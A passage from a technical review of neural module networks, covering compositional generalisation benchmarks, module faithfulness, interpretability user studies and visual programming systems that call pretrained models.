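In a word-module network, the low score in H could come from a mismatch between two modules. With a semantic parse, the "while spinning" module depends on the verb's attention map, but in training it received maps only from "walk" and "push", never from "pull". Each module may work well with the modules it was combined with in training, yet the two may fail together because "while spinning" has not learned to use the map from "pull". Extra training signals can help with such failures. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) improved a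 conventional recurrent network in both adverb conditions by training it to predict two additional sequences.

The commands in condition D contain no word for the new direction, so a low score there is not evidence about any particular noun or adjective. Kuo and colleagues write that building a network from the sentence does not help much when the sentence leaves out part of the problem.

Some failures result from gaps in the training data. In one condition of ReaSCAN, the commands contain two nested clauses, each beginning with "that is", such as "the red square that is in the same row as a blue cylinder that is in the same column as a green circle". A person takes the second clause to describe the cylinder. Sikarwar and colleagues' Transformer scored only 27 per cent, because it applied both clauses to the red square. When they replaced the second "that is" with "and", 93 per cent of its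 predictions stayed the same. But the training commands had never contained a second "that is", and nothing in them showed that it differs from "and". When the training data included nested clauses, the network carried out 86 per cent of commands with even deeper nesting. A module for "that is" would have had the same gap in its training data.

The format of the answers also affects scores. Vegner and colleagues discuss COGS, a test in which a network translates sentences into logical formulas. A revised version removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that preserved their meaning, and the same models then did much better on new sentence structures. Their original scores had partly measured how well they handled the notation.

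### Do faithful modules generalise better?

If networks generalised well because their modules had learned their intended functions, networks with more faithful modules should handle new combinations better. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on photographs and on text and got opposite results.

The NLVR2 photograph data was split into training and test sets in three ways. The first split had layouts of at most seven steps in training and longer ones in the test. The second had at most one *filter* module in training and at least two in the test. In the third, *filter* and *with-relation* never occurred together in training but always did in the test. Layer-count, Sum-count and the most faithful network were compared on these splits. The more faithful networks did not generalise better, and Layer-count, the least faithful of the three, tended to do best.

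The researchers give no figures for these splits, so the size of the difference is unknown. Even so, the result is a counterexample to judging the modules by the network's performance. One plausible reason is that Layer-count's counting module can make up for poor results from *find* and *filter* on new layouts as well as familiar ones. Layer-count was also the most accurate of the three on the ordinary test, so it may have started with an advantage.

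For DROP's text questions, the training set included questions that require a maximum or a "greater than" comparison, and the test set had questions that require a minimum or a "less than" comparison. Every network received the correct layouts. The answer score was 32.3 without labels for the modules' outputs and 78.3 with them.

This fits what happened with questions about the longest field goal, where *find* had learned to return only the longest one. Such a module works for a question about the maximum but not for one about the minimum, while a module that returns all the field goals works for both. But the labels also provided more information during training, and Subramanian and colleagues don't compare them with other extra information that leaves the modules unfaithful. The experiment therefore shows that supervising the modules can help greatly with new operations, but it doesn't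 establish that faithfulness is the cause.

The two results may differ because the NLVR2 tests rearranged familiar operations, some of which Layer-count could still bypass, while the DROP test introduced new ones. The answers to these new operations depend on information that a shortcut learned for "maximum" would discard.

### How finely to divide the network

Giving each word its own module divides the work very finely, and a finer division does not always handle new combinations better. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, varied how finely the work was divided while giving every network the correct layout. They treated a module network as an image encoder that extracts features, the modules arranged by the layout, and a classifier that gives the answer. Each of these three stages could use one module for everything,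 one for each group of related sub-tasks (such as all the colours), or one for each sub-task (such as "red").

For the middle stage, their grouped module works in two steps:

$$u = \text{ReLU}\big(A_g * [x; y] + a_g\big), \qquad \text{output} = \text{ReLU}\big(B_g * (\gamma_k \odot u) + b_g\big)$$

Here $k$ is the sub-task, $g$ is its group, $x$ and $y$ are the module's inputs, and $u$ is an intermediate result. All sub-tasks in a group share the weights $A_g$, $a_g$, $B_g$ and $b_g$, and only the list of numbers $\gamma_k$ is specific to each sub-task. The symbol $*$ means applying the same weights at every position in the image, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. So "red" and "blue" share most of their computation with each other but none with "large". If all sub-tasks form a single group, the formula describes an ordinary *find* module that receives a word.

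The first test used handwritten digits that vary in category, colour, size and lighting. These four properties have 21 possible values in total and 450 combinations, only some of which appeared in training. All the networks were close to perfect on familiar combinations, but much worse on new ones when training covered few combinations. Networks with a separate image encoder for each group of sub-tasks did best, in some cases by about 15 percentage points. Networks with a single module at every stage did worst, and those with one module per sub-task did clearly worse than those that grouped sub-tasks. Training on ten times as many images of the same combinations did not help, so a lack of examples for each module does not explain why one module per sub-task did worse than grouping.

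In SQOOP, the test with pairs of characters, the finer division had a small advantage instead. When D'Amario and colleagues made the test harder by showing only two characters in each image, the network whose middle stage had a separate module for each word scored 88.5 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the network with a shared module.

They then applied the grouped encoder to an existing module network on CLEVR-CoGenT, where the colours of cubes and cylinders change between training and test.

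| Questions | Shared encoder | Encoder for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| New combinations | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| New combinations, "what shape?" | 40 | 52 |
| New combinations, "what colour?" | 60 | 67 |
| New combinations, "same shape?" | 89 | 79 |

The grouped encoder made the network better on new combinations and worse on familiar ones, so ranking the two versions by their scores on familiar combinations would have put them in the wrong order for systematic generalisation. The change also raised the score on shape questions by 12 points, although the modules for those questions kept the same form. Anyone who judged the shape module by the earlier score would have attributed to it a fault that lay at least partly in the encoder.

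D'Amario and colleagues' results suggest that the single shared encoder in Kuo and colleagues' network may not be the best choice, although its task is easier because gSCAN has no real images.

### Replacing parts of a parser with simple rules

A network can also score well by using a much simpler skill than the one it seems to have. The Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Learner (Shi et al., 2019) learns to parse captions using the images they describe. It starts with single words and repeatedly joins the highest-scoring pair of neighbouring words or phrases until the caption forms one tree. Training rewards it for phrases that match the image. The results suggested that a network can learn syntax from images.

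Kojima, Averbuch-Elor and colleagues (2020), in *What is Learned in Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Acquisition*, tested this by making the parser simpler. The original represents each word by 512 numbers and scores pairs with a small trained network. In their simplest versions, each word has just one number and a fixed rule scores each pair:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{left}} + \tau\, x_{\text{right}}}{1 + \tau}$$

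With $\tau$ set to 20, the right-hand word counts for much more than the left-hand one, which suits English. When two words are joined, the phrase keeps the larger of their values. Suppose "holding" has the value 0.2, "an" 0.1 and "elephant" 0.9. The pair "holding an" scores 0.10 and "an elephant" scores 0.86, so the parser joins "an elephant" first and then adds "holding", which is how a linguist would group the words.

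This version reached an F1 score of 57.5 against the reference trees, while the original parser, trained under the same conditions, reached 54.9. A parser with one number per word can hardly distinguish nouns, verbs and prepositions in all the ways that syntax requires. Kojima and colleagues conclude that the number mostly reflects how concrete a noun is. In a closely related version with a trained weighted sum, the number had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with existing estimates of concreteness and 0.94 with estimates from the original parser.

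They also replaced every noun in the test captions with the word that their parser treated as most concrete, so "girl holding a picture" became "elephant holding an elephant". The original parser's score rose from 54.6 to 60.2. The replacement requires knowing which words are nouns, so it gives the parser some help, but it shows how well the parser can score by recognising nouns.

The simplified parsers did not produce exactly the same trees as the original. Under the best training conditions, one close variant's trees agreed with the original's at a score of 85.6, while two separately trained sets of originals agreed with each other at 92.8. The original may therefore have learned something more than concreteness, but its overall score is little evidence that it did.

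The same method could be used on word modules. An experimenter could replace the trained "small" module with a fixed rule that accepts sizes 1 and 2, leave the other modules unchanged and rerun the test. If the score stayed the same, the network could do equally well without comparing sizes, so its original score would not show that the trained "small" module compares them.

### From a network's score to one module

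How much a score reveals about one module depends on whether other modules can make up for its errors. Suppose that a command needs $n$ modules, that it fails whenever any of them is wrong, and that module $i$ is right for a share $p_i$ of the commands. The network's score $S$ then satisfies

$$S \le \min(p_1, \ldots, p_n)$$

A score of 94.9 per cent would mean that every module is right at least 94.9 per cent of the time. We could infer much less from a score of 21 per cent, because one bad module can produce it while all the others are perfect. Even good modules can produce a mediocre score. If four modules are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the network is right 81 per cent of the time.

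This lower limit no longer holds for a module if another module can compensate for it, as Layer-count did. The calculation also treats a module's output as right if it is good enough for the modules above, as when *find* does the work of *filter* and the count of black dogs is still correct. A high score can therefore show that the modules work together on commands like those in the test, but not what any one of them has learned.

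Scores are more informative when commands differ in only one respect. In condition G, Kuo and colleagues varied the number of training examples for "cautiously". With 1, 5, 10 and 50 examples, the semantic version carried out 1, 9, 37 and 46 per cent of the test commands. Its training included plenty of examples of the verbs, nouns and adjectives, so the failures probably come from the "cautiously" module or from its connection to the verb.

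Condition C could be broken down in a similar way. The target is always a red square, but a command can refer to it with or without the word "red". If the agent also failed on commands such as "walk to the small square", the "red" module could not be the cause of those failures, because it would not be part of the network. If the agent failed only when the command included "red", the problem would lie in the "red" module or in how it handles the map from "square". Kuo and colleagues report only an overall score of 67.7 per cent for the condition, which is compatible with either pattern.

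## What inspection is good for in practice

A developer can see from a score of 67.7 per cent on red squares that a network often fails, but not what to repair. Inspecting the modules should help with that. Papers on modular networks usually call them "transparent" or "interpretable", but these terms are vague. It is clearer to define transparency by its uses, which need different evidence: finding the faulty part, predicting a failure, or establishing after an accident why the system acted as it did.

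A developer looking for a faulty module can start with a map that looks wrong. To test whether that module caused the failure, the developer replaces its output with a correct one, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the network then behaves correctly. To show that an inspection method works in general, researchers would have to repeat this test on many failures and report how often the inspector had picked the right module.

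To test whether inspection helps people predict failure, an experiment can show them the network's intermediate steps but not the outcome, and ask them to judge whether it will succeed. They have to do better than chance, and ideally better than a simple alternative such as the network's own confidence. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help with prediction, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an imagined system that highlights punctuation marks.

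An accident investigator cares about one particular run, so averages over a test set are of limited help. The investigator needs a record complete enough to repeat the run, and then a causal test of whether the system would have acted differently on that run if the suspected part had worked. Even a clear result doesn't explain why the part was faulty, so the investigator also has to examine the training data and the design.

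### A robot picks up the wrong object

Suppose a robot with word modules receives the command "Pick up the small blue cup" and lifts a blue bowl. A semantic parse might arrange the modules in a chain from "cup" through "small" and "blue" to "pick up".

The developer checks the parse first, because it determines everything else. The layout should have a module for each word that matters, connected to the right neighbours. If the user had said "mug", and the robot had never learned that word, the layout might contain the module for "cup" instead, and the developer would see the substitution.

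The developer next checks the maps from the leaf upwards, preferably those from the first time step, since later ones may depend on what the robot has done in the meantime. The map from "cup" should mark every cup and nothing else. If it does, the developer compares the map that "small" received with the map it produced. The aim is to find the first module that turned a good input into a bad output, which may not be the first module whose map peaks on the wrong object.

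In this case, the map from "cup" might have most of its weight on the bowl. Kuo and colleagues write that errors of this kind will be evident from the maps, and this one is, but its cause is less clear. The "cup" module may have learned its word badly, or the shared image-processing network may produce nearly the same features for cups and bowls. If a "bowl" module also confuses the two objects in the same scene, the image network is the more likely cause. The developer can also replace the map with a good one that the "cup" module produced in a similar scene, and check whether the robot now takes the cup.

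Other faults would look different, or would not show at all:

| Fault | What the developer sees | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The parser attaches "blue" to the wrong noun | A wrong connection in the layout | Correct the parse and repeat the run |
| The "cup" module responds to bowls | Weight on the bowl in the first map | Insert a good map from "cup" |
| The image network confuses cups with bowls | Weight on the bowl, with similar errors in other modules | Run several word modules on the same scene |
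| "Small" uses a fixed cut-off for size | Correct maps in most scenes | Keep the command and change the sizes |
| "Pick up" relies on faint weights in the map, not its peak | Correct maps, wrong action | Insert maps from a scene with the objects swapped |
| "Pick up" follows a position stored earlier | Correct maps, wrong action | Swap the maps early in the run, then late |

The last two faults look the same from outside, as would a fault in the layer that chooses the action. One of the robot planner's two published failures was of this kind. Inspection still makes the parse and the object words less likely causes, so the developer has fewer places to search than in an undivided network.

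Repairing the fault is a separate problem. If the developer retrains the whole network on more commands with cups, training adjusts all the modules in those commands. The modules for "small" and "blue" may change along with the one for "cup", and the developer would have to check them again.

### Responsibility for an accident

In a passage on ethics, Kuo and colleagues argue that complex systems, especially end-to-end ones, have an attribution problem because people are largely uncertain why these systems fail. They want robots designed so that investigators can find out why a robot harmed someone or discriminated, and can assign "financial and legal liability as we do with all other engineered systems". For their own network, they claim only that reasoning "in the open through attention maps" can help pinpoint errors, and they did not test how well it does so.

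Suppose the bowl held hot soup and the robot burned someone. If the robot saved the command, its observations and the version of its weights, an investigator could recompute every map and state from the run. This would also work for a network without modules, but word modules add a small number of named places to examine and change. The investigator might replace the map from "cup" with a correct one and show that the robot would then have taken the cup. That would be good evidence of what went wrong inside the robot.

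Finding who is responsible for a faulty module is harder than finding the module. When a car's brakes fail, engineers can compare the part with its specification and find out who made it, but the "cup" module has no specification, because training never included the map it ought to produce. Its weights also depend on everything trained alongside it. Its developers may have chosen too few commands with cups, the image network may be at fault, or a later module may have compensated for the bad maps during training, as Layer-count did, so that nothing corrected them. The parser is most like an ordinary engineered part, because it often comes from someone else and a linguist can judge whether its output is right.

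This method is less suited to detecting discrimination. A robot might serve one group of people less carefully than another while each of its runs looks unremarkable. An investigator would have to compare many runs, because the maps from any one of them would reveal little.

### The Stack-NMN user study

People had often called modular networks interpretable before 2018, but Hu and colleagues knew of no research that had tested this with users. They ran two user experiments with questions from CLEVR, comparing MAC, which has no separate modules, with two versions of Stack-NMN, which gives its modules soft weights at every step. One version had learned from expert layouts and the other only from answers.

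In the first experiment, human evaluators saw what each network attended to in the image and in the question at every step, along with its final answer. For Stack-NMN, they also saw the name of the module with the most weight. They rated how well they could understand the reasoning, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear).

The second experiment tested whether the evaluators could use this understanding to judge if the network would get a question right, given its steps but not its final answer. Hu and colleagues chose the examples so that the network was right in half of them, which means guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

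| Network | Clarity rating | Accuracy in predicting failure | 95 per cent interval | Correct answers on CLEVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, with expert layouts | 3.47 | 0.545 | 0.476 to 0.614 | 96.5 |
| Stack-NMN, without layouts | 3.33 | 0.625 | 0.558 to 0.692 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 0.565 | 0.496 to 0.634 | 98.9 |

Both versions of Stack-NMN seemed much clearer to the evaluators than MAC. Some of this difference may be due to the display. MAC always took 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN's average, so the evaluators had more to follow. Labelling a step "find" also gives evaluators an interpretation of it, whether or not the module is really finding anything.

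The prediction results were much weaker. Only the version without layouts clearly beat chance, and its interval overlaps with MAC's. The widths of the intervals imply about 200 judgements per network, so the gap between its 0.625 and MAC's 0.565 is about 12 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 0.06 ± 0.10. The experiment therefore does not establish that modules helped people predict failure better than MAC's attention did, although Hu and colleagues conclude that their model is more interpretable on subjective and objective measures.

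People were worst at predicting the failures of the version they rated clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that this version had overfitted to the expert layouts. It may produce an intuitive layout because training rewarded it for imitating one, while solving the problem in some other way. Training rewarded the version without expert layouts only for correct answers, so its layouts may be closer to what it actually does. Expert layouts may therefore have made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

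This is a good hypothesis, but Hu and colleagues did not test it, and the difference it explains (0.08) could be due to chance. A more mundane possible explanation is that the version with layouts gets only 3.5 per cent of questions wrong, and the few remaining failures may be ones where every step looks normal. To separate the two explanations, researchers could score the modules' outputs in both versions, as Subramanian and colleagues later did for other networks, and have people judge questions that both versions get wrong.

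Even an accuracy of 0.625 would be of little use for supervising a network in practice, because failures are much rarer there than in the experiment. Without layouts, Stack-NMN gets about 70 of every 1,000 questions wrong. If people recognise failures and successes equally well, they would flag 44 of those 70 questions, but also 349 of the 930 that it gets right, so only about one in nine flagged questions would be a failure.

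### Programs that call pretrained models

In much current work, a language model reads the question and writes a short program that calls pretrained vision models, so researchers no longer train a module for each word or operation from scratch. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning*, trace this approach to neural module networks. Two systems from 2023, VisProg and ViperGPT, made the approach popular.

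*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how VisProg handles the question "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?" The program uses an object detector to find the laptop and the chair, then crops each from the photograph. It asks a question-answering model whether each object is plastic and combines the two answers with "or". The model wrongly answered "no" for the laptop, with a probability of 0.69, which made the final answer wrong. A person who reads the record of the run can find the faulty step in a few seconds.

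Anyone who knows a little programming can now read the layout, and much of it does what it appears to do. VLAgent, the system of Xu and colleagues, has 21 modules. Six call pretrained models for jobs such as detecting objects or describing an image, and the other 15 are ordinary code. The counting module returns the length of a list of boxes, so it cannot take over the detector's work the way Layer-count took over the work of *find*. The detector was trained to detect objects before anyone wrote the program. Readers also don't have to interpret faint weights in messages, because the modules exchange boxes, cropped images and words.

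Programs can still be wrong, as parses can. For the question "Do both the people have the same gender?", a language model wrote a program for VLAgent that located the people and then cropped the image to the box with the highest score. The program did this twice, so it checked the same girl's gender twice instead of comparing two people. Xu and colleagues added a component that looks for such errors and rewrites the program, in this case to use both boxes. A careful reader could also have found this error by reading the program, without running it.

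### Which claims researchers have measured

Researchers can locate faults more systematically when they know what each module is supposed to do. Wan and colleagues took 100 random examples from each of three sets of questions and sorted VisProg's errors by hand into wrong programs, wrong outputs from vision models, and other causes, such as a correct answer in different words. Most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. This is evidence for the first use of transparency, although the researchers judged the causes by inspection and did not confirm each one by correcting the faulty step.

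In *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) separated detection errors from program errors by substituting correct object detections. Their system answers questions such as which soda on a shelf contains the least sugar, using a program that selects the sodas, looks up their sugar content and takes the minimum. It answered 93.8 per cent of 20,000 test questions correctly, and 95.1 per cent when the researchers replaced its object detections with the true ones. Faulty detection therefore accounted for 1.3 percentage points of the error, and the researchers attribute the other 4.9 to faulty programs. For the most deeply nested questions, they attributed 1.5 points to detection and 13.4 to programs.

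Cheng and colleagues interpret these figures inconsistently, writing first that most remaining errors come from generating programs and then that the bottleneck has shifted "from logic to perception". The figures support the first claim. However, in every row of the published breakdown, the share attributed to programs is exactly the share of programs whose text differs from the reference program, which would mean that no differently written program ever gave the right answer. With another training method, their system wrote the reference program for 79.5 per cent of questions but answered 86.1 per cent correctly, so a differing program can evidently succeed. The 4.9 points attributed to programs may therefore be too high.

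The results of Wan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues also differ, with vision at fault in the first system and programs in the second. These results need not contradict each other. In the first study, a large language model wrote VisProg's programs, which were mostly short, whereas the second study used a much smaller model and questions with many nested steps. Developers therefore have to locate the faults in their own system rather than rely on someone else's analysis.

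*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete example of inspection leading to a repair. Its system receives a few images that follow an unstated rule and a few that do not. A vision-language model lists the objects and properties in the images, and a search looks for a program that separates the two groups. When the researchers read the programs and descriptions produced with Qwen3-VL, they found that some programs depended on the colours red and gold, which happened to appear in the images that followed the rule but were not part of it. Removing the two words from the vocabulary improved performance by 13.3 per cent.

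That result shows that inspection can find a shortcut and that the finding is useful. But the inspectors were the system's designers, and they worked on three tasks whose rules they already knew. A study like that of Hu and colleagues could test whether an ordinary user would have noticed the colours or predicted which images the system would get wrong.

Other claims are based only on the systems' design. Cheng and colleagues call their approach a step towards "trustworthy and auditable visual AI assistants", but no user or auditor took part in their experiments. Xu and colleagues display each program's run and say that this gives "intuitive interpretations", but their main results concern accuracy. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch, 2026) describes systems that reason with explicit logical rules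 as interpretable and transparent, but its experiments test whether a language model can write correct new rules. The claims may well be true, since a person can read a rule, but people also found Stack-NMN's layouts clear and could hardly predict its failures.

### What "small" means to a detector

The rules in the system of Eiter and colleagues include one for the word "small" in CLEVR questions:

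`state(T+1,ID) :- filter_small(T), state(T,ID), has_size(ID,small).`

Under this rule, an object still under consideration at step T stays under consideration at step T+1 if its size is "small". The rule is fully readable, but the size label comes from a neural network, the object detector. If the detector labels a large cube as small, the rule will wrongly keep the cube, even though each line of the reasoning is correct. The earlier question of what the "small" module had learned is now a question about what the detector learned.

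The rule also treats size as a fixed property of an object. That suits CLEVR, where objects come in two sizes, but it would fail in gSCAN, where size words are relative. A word module that received the other objects' positions and sizes could learn to compare them, but with a fixed label, the comparison has to be part of the program.

Wüst and colleagues ran into this problem. Their programs rarely used size when the vision-language model was InternVL3, although size mattered for the rules. The model had listed "small" and "large" among the relevant properties, but often left them out when it described individual objects. The researchers suggest that this is because size is relative and depends on context. After they added functions that query an object's size relative to the other objects, accuracy reached 96 per cent for one InternVL3 model, compared with 73 to 74 per cent for the two versions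 in their main experiment. Reading the descriptions showed that size was missing but not why the model left it out, so the researchers' explanation remains a guess.

Missing outputs can be harder to notice than wrong ones. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) turn safety regulations into programs that check photographs for violations. An object the detector misses becomes what they call a "silent gap" in the description of the scene. If a rule forbids handling food without gloves, the program reports a violation when the detector misses the gloves, but no violation when it misses the food. Both conclusions follow logically from the incomplete description. To reduce such gaps, they have a vision-language model suggest other words for the object until the detector finds it with enough confidence. VLAgent has a similar problem because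 its cropping module returns the whole image when the list of boxes is empty. A later step meant to identify the colour of a cup may then return the colour of something else. An inspector who reads only the program would not notice this, so the record of the run has to show the empty list.

A person can use the program to trace an error to a pretrained model, but the program doesn't show why that model failed. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models fail because they never encode the evidence they need or because they encode it but don't use it successfully. They trained small probes to find the relevant object and its colour, material or shape in the models' internal layers. By their estimate, the evidence was encoded in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. Allowing for the probes' own mistakes, the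 figures are at least 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. The two kinds of error might need different repairs, but a program's record would show only that the model received a question about a cup's colour, for example, and gave the wrong answer.

### Training the parts again

The comfortable assumption that each part has a fixed job also weakens when developers resume training. Wan and colleagues found that most of VisProg's errors came from its vision models, so they trained those models further, using only the final answers. An ordinary program blocks this, because it keeps only the top answer at each step. Their method keeps the probabilities instead. If the laptop is plastic with probability $a$ and the chair with probability $b$, then the probability of a "yes" to the question about either of them is

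$$P = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

Training can now raise or lower $P$ by adjusting the model that produces $a$ and $b$, but the correct final answer does not show which of the two should change. Suppose only the chair is plastic, and the model starts with $a = 0.3$ for the laptop and $b = 0.1$ for the chair. The right answer is "yes", so training pushes $P$ up. A small increase in $a$ raises $P$ by 0.9 times as much, and a small increase in $b$ by only 0.7 times as much. Training on this example will therefore push the laptop's probability up harder than the chair's, although the laptop is not plastic. This is the same as the black-dog problem, and it occurs here even though every part of the system began with a well-defined job.

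Other examples can correct such mistakes, and pretraining gives the models a much better start than random weights. Wan and colleagues report encouraging results, with accuracy rising from 51.0 to 54.7 per cent on GQA and from 73.6 to 81.2 per cent on NLVR2. In the examples they checked by hand, the vision models caused fewer errors after training. A model trained on GQA also improved on a different set of questions, which suggests that it learned more than shortcuts for GQA's answers. But classifying the causes of wrong answers does not reveal wrong steps that happen to lead to right answers.

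In another experiment, Wan and colleagues damaged half of the training programs by changing the inputs to modules or replacing one module with another. The trained system still scored 53.6 per cent on GQA and 77.8 per cent on NLVR2, well above its starting scores. They present this as robustness, and the undamaged half of the programs may explain it. But accuracy can therefore rise even when many of the programs train models for the wrong jobs, so a developer who wants to keep relying on the modules' names would have to test the models' outputs again after training.
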